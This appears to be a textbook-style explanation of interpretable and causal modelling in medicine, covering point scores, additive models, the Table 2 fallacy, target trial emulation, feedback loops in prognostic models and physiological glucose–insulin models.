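A person can read the whole calculation of an interpretable model, so it does not need a SHAP plot, which describes an opaque model from outside. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines interpretable models by the limits that builders place on their form, and notes that useful limits differ by field. Most health record data amount to a table of named measurements, for which builders usually limit the number of terms in the model or how freely those terms combine. Limiting the number of pixels would make little sense for an X-ray.

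### Point scores and rule lists

Doctors have written hundreds of point scores by hand. Nurses using the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool tick up to 18 items each shift and add up the points. For example, a patient gets 1 point for being aged 60 to 69 and 2 for being aged 70 to 79. Cut-offs at 6 and 13 points separate low, moderate and high risk.

A computer can also choose the points. RiskSLIM, a method that Rudin describes, searches whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the score that minimises

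average log loss + λ × (number of items with non-zero points)

The person building the score sets λ, the penalty for adding an item. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build such a score by hand.

A rule list checks conditions in order and stops at the first that applies. Rudin's example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use and that has more than 130 inputs.

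Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, used about 34,000 hospital admissions to recalculate the points in the Johns Hopkins fall-risk tool. They required that no item subtract points and that, for example, an older age group never score lower than a younger one. With some extra items from the record, AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.91. At the 6-point cut-off, both versions flagged 95 percent of high-risk admissions, but the share of low-risk admissions flagged fell from 46 to 33 percent.

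The researchers mostly based the "high risk" label on how many intensive precautions, such as bed alarms, a patient had received, rather than on whether the patient fell, because falls are rare and nurses work to prevent them. The nurses choosing those precautions already had the old score. The study therefore shows that the new points agree better with nurses' precautions, which is weaker evidence that they predict falls better.

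### Reading a risk from an additive model

An additive model replaces fixed points with curves:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Here E[y] is the predicted probability p, and g converts it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The starting value b is the same for everyone, and each curve f gives the contribution of one feature. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is an ordinary logistic regression. More flexible curves can show that both very low and very high temperatures are dangerous.

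Builders can add a pairwise term, f₁₂(x₁, x₂), when the effect of one feature depends on another. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the term for age and cancer added the most risk for the youngest adults with cancer, a pattern that separate curves for age and cancer could not have represented.

To calculate a patient's risk, a reader finds the height of each curve at the patient's value, adds the heights and converts the total to a probability. The table shows this calculation for an 86-year-old with asthma and a fever above 41.5°C. The values for age and fever are approximate and come from the pneumonia model. The asthma value is what a model would learn from the invented hospital described earlier, where 9.0 percent of patients with asthma died, compared with 10.8 percent of the others.

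| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Starting value (a risk of about 10%) | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature above 41.5°C | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.20 |
| All other terms (assumed) | 0.00 |
| Total | −1.05 |

The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^1.05), or 26 percent. For an otherwise identical 40-year-old, the age term would be about −0.27 and the risk 16 percent. These figures are the model's own calculation, so they cannot misrepresent how it reaches its prediction.

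### How accurate the additive models were

Caruana and colleagues trained their pneumonia models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. To predict readmission within 30 days, they used 3,956 features, training on 195,901 patients and testing on 100,823 from the following year.

| Model | AUROC, death from pneumonia | AUROC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
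| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairwise terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The comparison omits the neural networks of the 1990s, which had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia data. That would put them roughly level with the best additive model. Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from using exact measurements. The logistic regression used ranges that doctors had chosen, such as ages 69 to 72, and the additive model lost about 0.01 when the researchers gave it the same ranges.

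The pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough for a group of clinicians to examine the graph of each one. The readmission model has more than 4,000, too many to check this way. But software can sort the terms by size for a single patient, which gives a doctor an explanation they can follow. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93 percent, the four largest terms all counted earlier hospital stays, over the past 3, 6 and 12 months and over the whole record.

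### Editing a term

In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana reports that a history of heart disease also lowered the model's predicted risk of death from pneumonia, as asthma, lung disease and chest pain did. He calls the unedited model a good one for a health insurer, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

An editor can set a curve to zero or redraw it. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not systematically raise or lower predictions. Setting the asthma term to zero would raise the 86-year-old's predicted risk from 26 to 30 percent.

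Zero is still the wrong value if asthma is dangerous. In the invented hospital, 16 percent of patients with asthma would have died if they had received intensive care only as often as everyone else. That corresponds to a contribution of about +0.45 and a risk of 40 percent for this patient. Fitting the model to recorded deaths produces −0.20, so the corrected value has to come from another source, such as a study of how asthma patients fare under different care or a clinician's judgement. The hospital should record that source.

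Caruana advises builders to leave suspect features in during training and edit them afterwards, because a model can also learn the asthma pattern from correlated features such as wheezing.

Even then, deletion may not give the desired result. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an additive model on a US telephone survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. It detected a smaller share of women's heart attacks than of men's, by an average of 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term involving sex reduced the gap to 4.3 points. The remaining gap must have come from other features that differ between men and women.

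Bin Tareaf and colleagues read this as a disparity that deletion only partly removed. But shrinking the sex terms instead of deleting them left a similar gap and a smaller difference in false alarms, so full deletion may have overcorrected and left men worse off. The researchers reduced the gap to 1.0 point by also adjusting the starting value for each sex until detection rates were about equal, a target they had to choose themselves.

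### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, and that a separate explanation of an opaque model is a poor substitute. If the explanation always matched the model, it could replace the model. If it matches only 90 percent of the time, users cannot tell which cases are in the other 10 percent. This argument is persuasive for explanations that imitate the whole model but less so for narrower claims, because "changing this entry lowers the output by 0.20" can be exactly true even though it could not replace the model.

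Her practical arguments are harder to answer. Staff often know something that isn't in the database, and they can't adjust for it sensibly unless they can see what the model has already counted. Complicated models also create more chances for error. If people enter 130 items by hand and get 1 percent wrong, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake. And a company that sells predictions from a secret model may profit from its complexity while its errors harm patients.

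Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Limited data usually allow many different models to perform almost equally well, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. She argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes an interpretable model, but admits that finding one can take considerable computing and expertise.

She proposes that regulators ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how well interpretable models performed on the same task. Grote also considers interpretable design the most promising way to overcome opacity in medical machine learning.

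### Whether readability costs accuracy

Caruana holds that the trade-off has disappeared for tabular data. Several recent comparisons support him, but others found a cost.

Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, predicted first falls and related injuries from the health records of 245,614 Scottish patients. They measured accuracy with the C-index, a counterpart of AUROC for predicting the time until an event. A standard regression scored 0.805 and an opaque random forest 0.820. The researchers then used SHAP to find patterns in the forest and added them to the regression, which raised its score to 0.815. The improved regression is a fixed formula, but it contains 221 interactions between features, so a clinician probably could not read it.

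| Study | Outcome | Readable model | Best opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Past heart attack (survey) | 0.843 | 0.844 |
| Yan and colleagues | First fall or related injury | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Ganjkhanloo and colleagues | High-risk label based mainly on precautions | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The loss in the last row is the largest, but that score had to keep the existing tool's simple form. An additive model with curves and pairwise terms might have done better. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also reports "a real accuracy cost", with 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one. That additive model used splines, a type of smooth curve that Caruana and colleagues had found less accurate than curves built from small decision trees.

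These results support Rudin's claim that a readable model need not perform worse, but a hospital cannot assume this will hold for its own task. The choice of features can matter far more than the choice of model. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two features that often follow a heart diagnosis, such as a chest scan, the scores of all ten of their models fell by about 0.05, while the gap between the best and worst models was under 0.005.

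### Rules drafted by a language model

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, use a language model to write clinical rules as a short computer program. It receives statistical summaries of the training data and suggests medically sensible thresholds. Software then tests the rules and sends their errors back to the language model for small revisions, keeping each valid version. Only the finished rules classify patients. In one critical-care example, the first draft caught 95 percent of cases but correctly cleared only 15 percent of the other patients, and later versions corrected much of that imbalance.

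Xu and colleagues emphasise their results from training on very little data. They report F1, which combines the share of true cases flagged with the share of flagged patients who are true cases. When trained on ten people to detect depression from blood measurements, their rules scored 0.623 and CORELS scored 0.411. With 3,000 people, their rules scored 0.621 and the best boosted trees scored 0.688.

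The small-sample result is less impressive than it looks because half of the test patients had depression, so a rule that flagged everyone would have scored 0.667. The drafted rules flagged most patients, and only 53 percent of those flagged had depression. The critical-care results are better evidence, with 64 percent correct after ten training patients and about 70 percent after 3,000.

The rules output only yes or no, so nobody can check their calibration or move the threshold. The saved versions do let an auditor see exactly what changed, but the language model's stated reasons for a change deserve the same caution as its other rationales. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that auditability does not guarantee causal validity or clinical safety.

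### The Table 2 fallacy

The Table 2 fallacy is the mistake of reading every coefficient in a regression as an effect. It is named after the table where medical papers often list the coefficients. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) illustrates it with a hypothetical study of whether HIV infection causes strokes. Age and smoking affect the risk of both HIV and stroke, and age also affects smoking. The researchers include both in the regression to remove confounding, but the resulting coefficients measure different things.

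| Coefficient | If the study has recorded every common cause | If something unrecorded causes both smoking and stroke |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | The whole effect of HIV | Still the whole effect of HIV |
| Smoking | Its effect, except the part that acts through HIV | Confounded by the unrecorded cause |
| Age | Its effect, except the parts that act through smoking and HIV | Distorted, because smoking is a collider of age and the unrecorded cause |

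The regression could be readable and estimate the effect of HIV correctly, but still mislead a doctor about smoking. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model adjusts every variable for the same set of others, although each may need a different set. *Reflection on modern methods* concludes that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. *Table 2 Fallacy* (Tennant, 2020) applies this point to algorithms under the subtitle "why interpretation needs more than transparency".

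The same applies to the curves of an additive model. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing correlated features would change the remaining curves, even though the patients would be the same. Sensible-looking points are not evidence of causation either. Because its builders ruled out negative points, the revised falls score could never show a danger as protective, as the asthma term did.

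### Criteria for choosing

A committee can apply Rudin's weaker proposal itself by asking the vendor how a readable model performed on the same patients with the same features. The readable model should be a strong one, such as an additive model with pairwise terms. According to Caruana, free software now makes such models about as easy to train as boosted trees, so the hospital's own analysts may be able to fit one.

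The committee should decide in advance how much accuracy it would give up for a readable model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a margin of 0.005 in AUROC, but a committee can more easily judge a difference in missed cases and false alarms at the threshold staff will use. It should compare calibration separately.

A readable model is the better choice if the loss of accuracy is acceptable, clinicians will examine the model's terms, and someone has the authority to correct them. A model with thousands of terms or hundreds of interactions may need the same outside checks as an opaque one. Readability matters more when staff must combine the estimate with facts missing from the record, such as a dizzy spell the patient has just mentioned.

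If the opaque model detects substantially more disease, as it may with images, the committee can accept it for a defined use based on tests on the hospital's own patients. If either kind of model will be used to decide what to change in a patient's care, the committee should ask for evidence about the effect of that change.

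## Building models that support causal or mechanistic claims

For many treatment decisions, nobody has run a randomised trial, but researchers can still try to go beyond association in two ways. They can combine health records with explicit assumptions about what causes what to estimate how patients would fare under each treatment. They can also write equations for the relevant part of the body and fit them to measurements from the patient.

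### Imitating a trial with health records

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many pneumonia deaths its intensive care unit prevents. Its analysts can describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then copy the design as closely as the records allow. Epidemiologists call this target trial emulation. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, list what the description must specify. For the pneumonia question it might read:

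- Eligible patients: adults who arrive with pneumonia and have not yet received intensive care.
- Treatments: intensive care from arrival, or ordinary care.
- Assignment: by chance among patients who are alike in the recorded respects. A trial would guarantee this, but the analysts have to assume it.
- Start of follow-up: the moment of the admission decision.
- Outcome: death within thirty days.
- Comparison: the death rate if every eligible patient received intensive care, against the rate if none did.

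In a trial, researchers confirm that a patient is eligible, assign a treatment and start follow-up at almost the same time. Analysts working from existing records have to choose these times afterwards, and a bad choice can bias the results more than confounding does. Suppose they start follow-up at arrival but count anyone who reaches intensive care within three days as an intensive care patient. Someone who dies on the first day while waiting for a bed then counts as a death under ordinary care, while everyone in the intensive care group has, by definition, survived long enough to get a bed. Epidemiologists call this period of guaranteed survival immortal time. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which this error produced a hazard ratio of 0.56, which would mean the treatment nearly halved the rate of bad outcomes. When the researchers copied a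 trial's design instead, the ratio was 1.12, which was compatible with the trial and suggested no benefit.

Including patients who are already on a treatment causes a similar problem. An early study comparing women who were taking hormone therapy with women who were not suggested that the therapy protected against heart disease, but a later trial found that it raised the risk. The early study was less likely to include women who had developed heart disease soon after starting the therapy. Other researchers reanalysed its data, comparing women who were just starting the therapy with women who were not, and found an increase in risk similar to the trial's. Such errors are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that 70 percent of a sample of 200 observational drug studies had at least one bias caused by the study's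 design.

### Adjusting for the assumed causes

The analysts next draw a causal diagram. For the invented hospital used earlier to explain the asthma pattern, the diagram has three arrows: asthma → intensive care, asthma → death, and intensive care → death. Intensive care was an intermediate when the question was how asthma affects survival. Now the question is how intensive care affects survival, so asthma is a confounder and the analysts should adjust for it. They should not adjust for consequences of the treatment, such as blood pressure on the second day, because that could hide part of the benefit.

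Let X be the type of care, Y death, and Z the confounder, here asthma. The adjustment formula is:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

For each group of patients defined by a value of Z, the analysts take the death rate among those who received care x. They then average these rates, weighting each by the group's share of all patients. The crude death rate averages the same rates but weights each by the group's share of the patients who received x, which is P(Z = z | X = x).

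Suppose that 10 percent of 10,000 patients have asthma.

| | Deaths under ordinary care | Deaths under intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 864 of 7,200 (12%) | 108 of 1,800 (6%) |
| With asthma | 18 of 100 (18%) | 72 of 900 (8%) |
| Crude rate | 882 of 7,300 (12.1%) | 180 of 2,700 (6.7%) |
| Adjusted rate | 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 18 = 12.6% | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2% |

The crude gap is 5.4 percentage points and the adjusted gap is 6.4. Patients with asthma make up a third of those in intensive care but only 1.4 percent of those in ordinary care, so the crude comparison makes intensive care look less useful than it is.

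Adjusting for a confounder can reverse a result. *Visual Analytics for Causal Reasoning from Real-World Health Data* (Wang, Borland and Gotz, 2025) uses a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones as an example. Treatment A succeeded in 78 percent of patients and treatment B in 83 percent. But A did better for both small stones (93 against 87 percent) and large ones (73 against 69 percent). Its overall rate was lower because doctors had used it mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. Applying the adjustment formula to account for stone size gives 83 percent for A and 78 percent for B.

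### The three assumptions

An adjusted figure is an estimate of an effect only if certain assumptions hold.

- No unmeasured confounding. Among patients with the same recorded confounders, those who got intensive care must be no sicker or healthier, on average, than those who did not.
- Some chance of each treatment for every kind of patient. The 100 patients with asthma who received ordinary care have to represent all 1,000. If the hospital had sent every patient with asthma to intensive care, the formula would have no death rate to use for them under ordinary care.
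- A well-defined treatment. "Intensive care" must mean much the same thing for everyone, and one patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome. If the hospital really did admit all 10,000 patients to intensive care, its nurses would be stretched and the 6.2 percent would probably not hold.

Estimating a treatment's effect from health records requires assuming that the records capture every factor affecting both treatment and outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, point out that data can test only the second assumption. The first is usually harder to defend. For example, a doctor deciding on intensive care can see how ill the patient looks, which the record may not show.

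The table below shows the effect an unrecorded difference could have. Both rows exactly match the recorded death rates for patients without asthma, which were 12 percent under ordinary care and 6 percent under intensive care.

| What the record omits | Ordinary care | Intensive care | True effect of intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity, with doctors sending sicker patients to intensive care | 10% are severe cases. 30% of these die, and 10% of the others. | 50% are severe cases. 10% of these die, and 2% of the others. | Lowers deaths from 13.6% to 3.4% |
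| Frailty, with doctors keeping frail patients out of intensive care | 20% are frail. 44% of these die, and 4% of the others. | 5% are frail. 44% of these die, and 4% of the others. | None |

The same records are therefore compatible with a benefit of 10 points, 6 points or zero, however many patients they cover. Sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden difference would have to be to change the conclusion. Frailty could account for the whole benefit in the second row only if it were four times as common in ordinary care and multiplied the risk of death by eleven. Clinicians at the hospital can say whether that is plausible, and whether there is a record of severity that the analysts could add.

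Doutreligne and colleagues followed all these steps to study a question that trials had already addressed. Patients with sepsis often need fluid through a drip, and doctors sometimes add albumin, a blood protein, to the usual salt solutions. Pooled trials had found no clear effect on deaths within 28 days. The researchers used the records of 18,421 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, of whom 3,559 had received albumin. Those patients were sicker, and 80 percent of them needed drugs to maintain their blood pressure, compared with 42 percent of the others.

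The estimate agreed with the trials when the analysis used a full list of confounders and flexible statistical models. Leaving out laboratory results and other biological measurements introduced a sizeable bias, but leaving out the other drugs patients received made little difference. Allowing more than 24 hours for treatment to start made albumin look markedly better, because of immortal time bias. The researchers then estimated that albumin helps patients with septic shock, patients over 60 and men. One trial supports the septic shock finding. The other two findings are less secure, because a model can match the trials on the average effect and still be wrong about a subgroup. The researchers also knew the trial results when they judged which statistical method was best, and a hospital with a new question would not have such results to guide its choice.

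### How often the estimates match trials

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 106 attempts to imitate a specific trial using observational data, and compares each estimated effect with the trial's own estimate. In the table, an imitation is "close" if researchers could measure the outcome and comparison treatment well and avoided certain known problems, such as treatment that starts in hospital, where insurance data may not show it.

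| | Pairs | Correlation between the estimates | Difference small enough to be chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All imitations | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| Close imitations | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |

An earlier project, RCT-DUPLICATE, imitated 32 trials using US insurance claims and found a correlation of 0.82, or 0.93 for the 16 closest imitations. Its organisers chose trials that looked feasible to imitate, as *DESIGN DIFFERENCES EXPLAIN VARIATION IN RESULTS* explains, so these figures show how well the method works in favourable conditions. Most of its pairs are also among the 106.

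These results are encouraging, but the 79 percent is a generous measure of agreement, because chance can explain even a large difference between two imprecise estimates. Only half of the pairs agreed fully on whether the treatment had a statistically significant effect. Some failures have an obvious cause. For example, two imitations of a trial in which 66 percent of participants were men used data on US veterans, 98.8 percent of whom were men.

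All the imitations were also published after their trials, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, so researchers could have adjusted their methods until their results matched the trial's. Wang, Tang and colleagues cite an older comparison limited to observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies tended to exaggerate the benefit considerably, although most did not use the target trial framework. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because records cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding. A careful imitation is good evidence when no trial exists, but a committee should expect some of these estimates to be wrong and ask how closely the data could follow the trial's design.

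### Prediction under intervention

The discussion so far concerns average effects, but a doctor needs a risk estimate for her patient. An ordinary model estimates P(Y | Z = z), the risk of outcome Y for patients with features z under the care such patients usually received. Prediction under intervention estimates P(Y | do(X = x), Z = z), the risk for patients with the same features if the doctor chose treatment x.

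If the invented hospital has one bed left, predictions under intervention favor giving it to a patient with asthma over a patient without it. If the assumptions hold, the bed lowers the risk of the patient with asthma by 10 percentage points, from 18 to 8 percent, and the other patient's by only 6. An ordinary model makes the patient without asthma seem to need the bed more, because it predicts a risk of 10.8 percent for that patient and 9.0 percent for the patient with asthma.

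Adding the treatment to an ordinary model as a feature does not usually let the model predict what would happen if the treatment changed. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk built on the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11 percent. If the medication entry is changed to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8 percent, probably because people on medication had high blood pressure in the past, which the model does not include. A doctor who read the difference as the effect of stopping the medication might take her off a drug that protects her.

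Training only on untreated patients, or only on treated ones, has the same fault. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should receive it. Ignoring treatment altogether causes the same problem as in the asthma example. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, does not account for people in its data who started statins later, so a low predicted risk may partly reflect the drug.

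Checking a prediction under intervention is difficult because each patient receives only one of the treatments. Developers can restrict the test to patients who followed the treatment and give more weight to those who resemble the excluded patients. This works only if enough patients stayed on the treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) also suggests varying the assumed effect by 10 or 20 percent to see how much the predictions worsen. For example, if a patient's untreated risk is 20 percent and a drug removes a quarter of it, her treated risk is 15 percent. If the drug's effect is a fifth smaller than assumed, her treated risk is 16 percent, a difference that would rarely change a decision.

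### How an accurate model can harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ordinary model can stay accurate and still be unsafe to use for treatment decisions. Its example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer.

1. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all such patients. Because of the side effects, it decides to keep the treatment for those likely to live longest.
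2. It trains a model on past patients to predict survival at six months from how fast the tumour grows. Of every 100 patients, 60 with slow-growing tumours survived and 40 with fast-growing tumours did. The model learns these rates correctly.
3. The hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, because their predicted survival is poor.
4. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Without it, only 20 of 100 patients with these tumours survive. Patients with slow-growing tumours gain nothing from the treatment and continue to receive it.
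5. The gap between the groups has widened from 60 against 40 to 60 against 20, so the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better. With equal numbers in each group, its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

The hospital's monitoring would show an improvement even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours died. The original model correctly predicted survival under the past policy of treating everyone, but the hospital used the prediction to end that policy.

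Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUROC never falls in this setting if a hospital gives a treatment only to patients with a good predicted outcome and the treatment harms nobody. The AUROC can also rise when care improves, as it would if the hospital had previously treated no one and the same rule gave some patients a useful treatment. The AUROC falls when doctors successfully treat the patients at highest risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of septic shock. When doctors respond with fluids and drugs and the shock does not occur, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

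Checking calibration would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicted 40 percent survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent survived, but it would not have shown whether the model caused the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, then it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed only treatments that make no difference to the outcome. Perfect calibration both before and after is therefore a sign that the model is useless for choosing treatments.

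Retraining can make the harm permanent. In an illustration by Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital's rule denies ECMO to anyone below 10 percent. Those patients die without it. The model, retrained on their deaths, then predicts a 0 percent chance of survival, even if ECMO has improved in the meantime.

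The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They show that the harm can occur under ordinary conditions, but not how often it does. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) reject the claim that any non-causal prediction model may be futile or harmful. They consider it overstated because such models aim to estimate a risk, not the effect of changing it. That defence is sound for a model that informs a patient or helps a family to plan, but it does not cover a threshold used to decide who gets treated. For that use, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of treatment effects and a randomised trial of the model itself.

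### Searching for the causal diagram automatically

Experts supply the causal diagram in all of these methods, whereas causal discovery algorithms try to work it out from the data. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains a widely used algorithm called PC. It starts with a line between every pair of variables, then removes a line whenever the two variables are unrelated, either in the whole data set or among patients with the same values of certain other variables. In the simulated kidney patients, for example, it would remove the line between smoking and kidney disease, which are unrelated among patients with the same hypertension status.

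The PC algorithm then turns the remaining lines into arrows where it can, but the data often don't determine a direction. The chains smoking → hypertension → kidney disease and kidney disease → hypertension → smoking produce the same pattern of associations, and so does a diagram in which hypertension causes both of the others. A collider, which is a shared effect of two variables, produces a different pattern because its causes are unrelated in the whole data set but become related among patients who share the effect. PC can therefore draw arrows into colliders and sometimes deduce other arrows from them, and it leaves the rest as plain lines.

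Even this partial answer depends on strong assumptions. PC assumes that the data contain every common cause. A related algorithm, FCI, drops this assumption and marks where a hidden cause might be responsible, but it leaves more undecided. Both also assume that no two effects cancel out. If 72 percent rather than 90 percent of the invented hospital's asthma patients received intensive care, their overall death rate would be 10.8 percent, the same as everyone else's. An algorithm would find no association between asthma and death and remove the line between them, although asthma raises the risk at each level of care. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near cancellation has the same result in a limited sample.

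Causal diagrams also become harder to build as the number of variables grows. Three variables allow 25 diagrams without loops, ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, and hospital records can contain thousands of variables. Wang, Borland and Gotz doubt that anyone could compute a reliable diagram at that scale, or that a clinician could read it. Removing a line from the diagram depends on a statistical test, and one mistaken test can lead to wrong arrows elsewhere, though an auditor can trace each missing line to a particular test. The diagram is a reasonable list of suggestions for experts to criticise, but not a sufficient basis for changing a patient's treatment.

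### The minimal model of glucose and insulin

A causal diagram with the right arrows still doesn't describe what happens along them. Physiological models do, for the few parts of the body that scientists understand well enough to put into equations. One of the best known is the minimal model, which Richard Bergman, Claudio Cobelli and colleagues published in 1979 to measure how well a person's body responds to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. It has two equations:

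dG/dt = −(p₁ + X) G + p₁ G_b

dX/dt = −p₂ X + p₃ (I − I_b)

G is the blood glucose level, I is the insulin level, and G_b and I_b are their fasting values. X, which stood for a treatment above, is now the action of insulin in the tissues, which builds up and fades with a delay. The left-hand sides are rates of change per minute. The parameter p₁ sets how fast glucose returns to its fasting level without extra insulin, p₂ sets how fast insulin's action fades, and p₃ sets how strongly insulin builds up that action. The ratio p₃/p₂ measures insulin sensitivity.

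To fit the model to a patient, a doctor injects glucose and takes blood samples over about three hours. A computer puts the measured insulin into the second equation and adjusts the parameters until the first equation reproduces the measured glucose. Suppose p₁ is 0.02 and the patient's fasting glucose is 90 mg/dL. If her glucose is 200 mg/dL and insulin has not started to act, her glucose falls by 0.02 × (200 − 90) = 2.2 mg/dL per minute. Once X reaches 0.01, it falls by (0.02 + 0.01) × 200 − 0.02 × 90 = 4.2 mg/dL per minute. In a patient with half her insulin sensitivity, the same insulin would raise X only to 0.005, and glucose would fall by 3.2 mg/dL per minute.

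This model is mechanistic because each term represents something the body does. It can predict the response to an insulin dose that no patient in the data received, provided the equations still hold at that dose. Researchers checked it against the glucose clamp, a laboratory procedure that infuses insulin at a fixed rate and measures how much glucose a person needs to keep their blood glucose constant. The two methods agree fairly well in healthy people and less well in people with type 2 diabetes.

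Even good measurements may not determine a model's parameters. If insulin stays constant for long enough, X settles at (p₃/p₂) × (I − I_b). Doubling both p₂ and p₃ leaves that value unchanged, so data from this steady state determine only their ratio, and modellers call the separate parameters unidentifiable. A model with the wrong values in the right ratio would fit these data perfectly but mispredict how quickly a new dose takes effect. Meals make this worse, because either fast sugar absorption or a poor response to insulin could cause a high glucose reading after lunch.

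### The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose with a sensor and delivers insulin through a pump. An algorithm sets the dose, and too much could kill them. The Universities of Virginia and Padova built a simulator in which developers can test such algorithms before trying them on patients. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review, describes the simulator's equations for glucose, the stomach and gut, and insulin, and its models of sensor and pump errors. The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is a set of parameter values that the simulator's developers drew from distributions meant to match the variation among real patients.

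In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for preclinical animal trials of these algorithms, but not for trials in people. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, says that the simulator can run a full day in under two seconds, which makes it easy to try extreme situations and discard bad designs, but warns that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in patients. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* reports that the FDA has since accepted the simulator for preclinical tests of some insulins and glucose sensors too.

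A simulator can lack a process and still pass tests that do not depend on it. In many people, insulin works better at some times of day than at others, and glucose often rises before breakfast. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2026 review, reports that the simulator's 2008 and 2013 versions omitted both patterns, so the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. This mattered little when simulating one meal, but an algorithm that did well over a simulated day might have given patients the wrong dose every morning. A version published in 2017 added the daily rhythm. Its developers calibrated it with a test meal and three chemical tracers, which help to distinguish the meal's glucose from glucose released by the liver. Its simulated days closely resembled readings from real patients' sensors.

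Simulating a realistic group of patients is easier than predicting how one patient will respond. Developers can use the 300 virtual patients to test whether an algorithm is safe across a wide range of patients. To predict the response of a particular patient, a doctor has to estimate that patient's parameters, usually from a glucose sensor and a rough record of meals, without tracer measurements.

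### Joining equations to neural networks

When part of the physiology is unknown, modellers can let a neural network stand in for it. A simple hybrid adds a network N to the minimal model's first equation:

dG/dt = −(p₁ + X) G + p₁ G_b + N(exercise, stress, time of day)

In a hybrid model, equations represent what physiologists know about insulin, and training adjusts a neural network to account for what they leave out. This usually takes less data than learning from scratch, and the equations limit how implausible the predictions can be.

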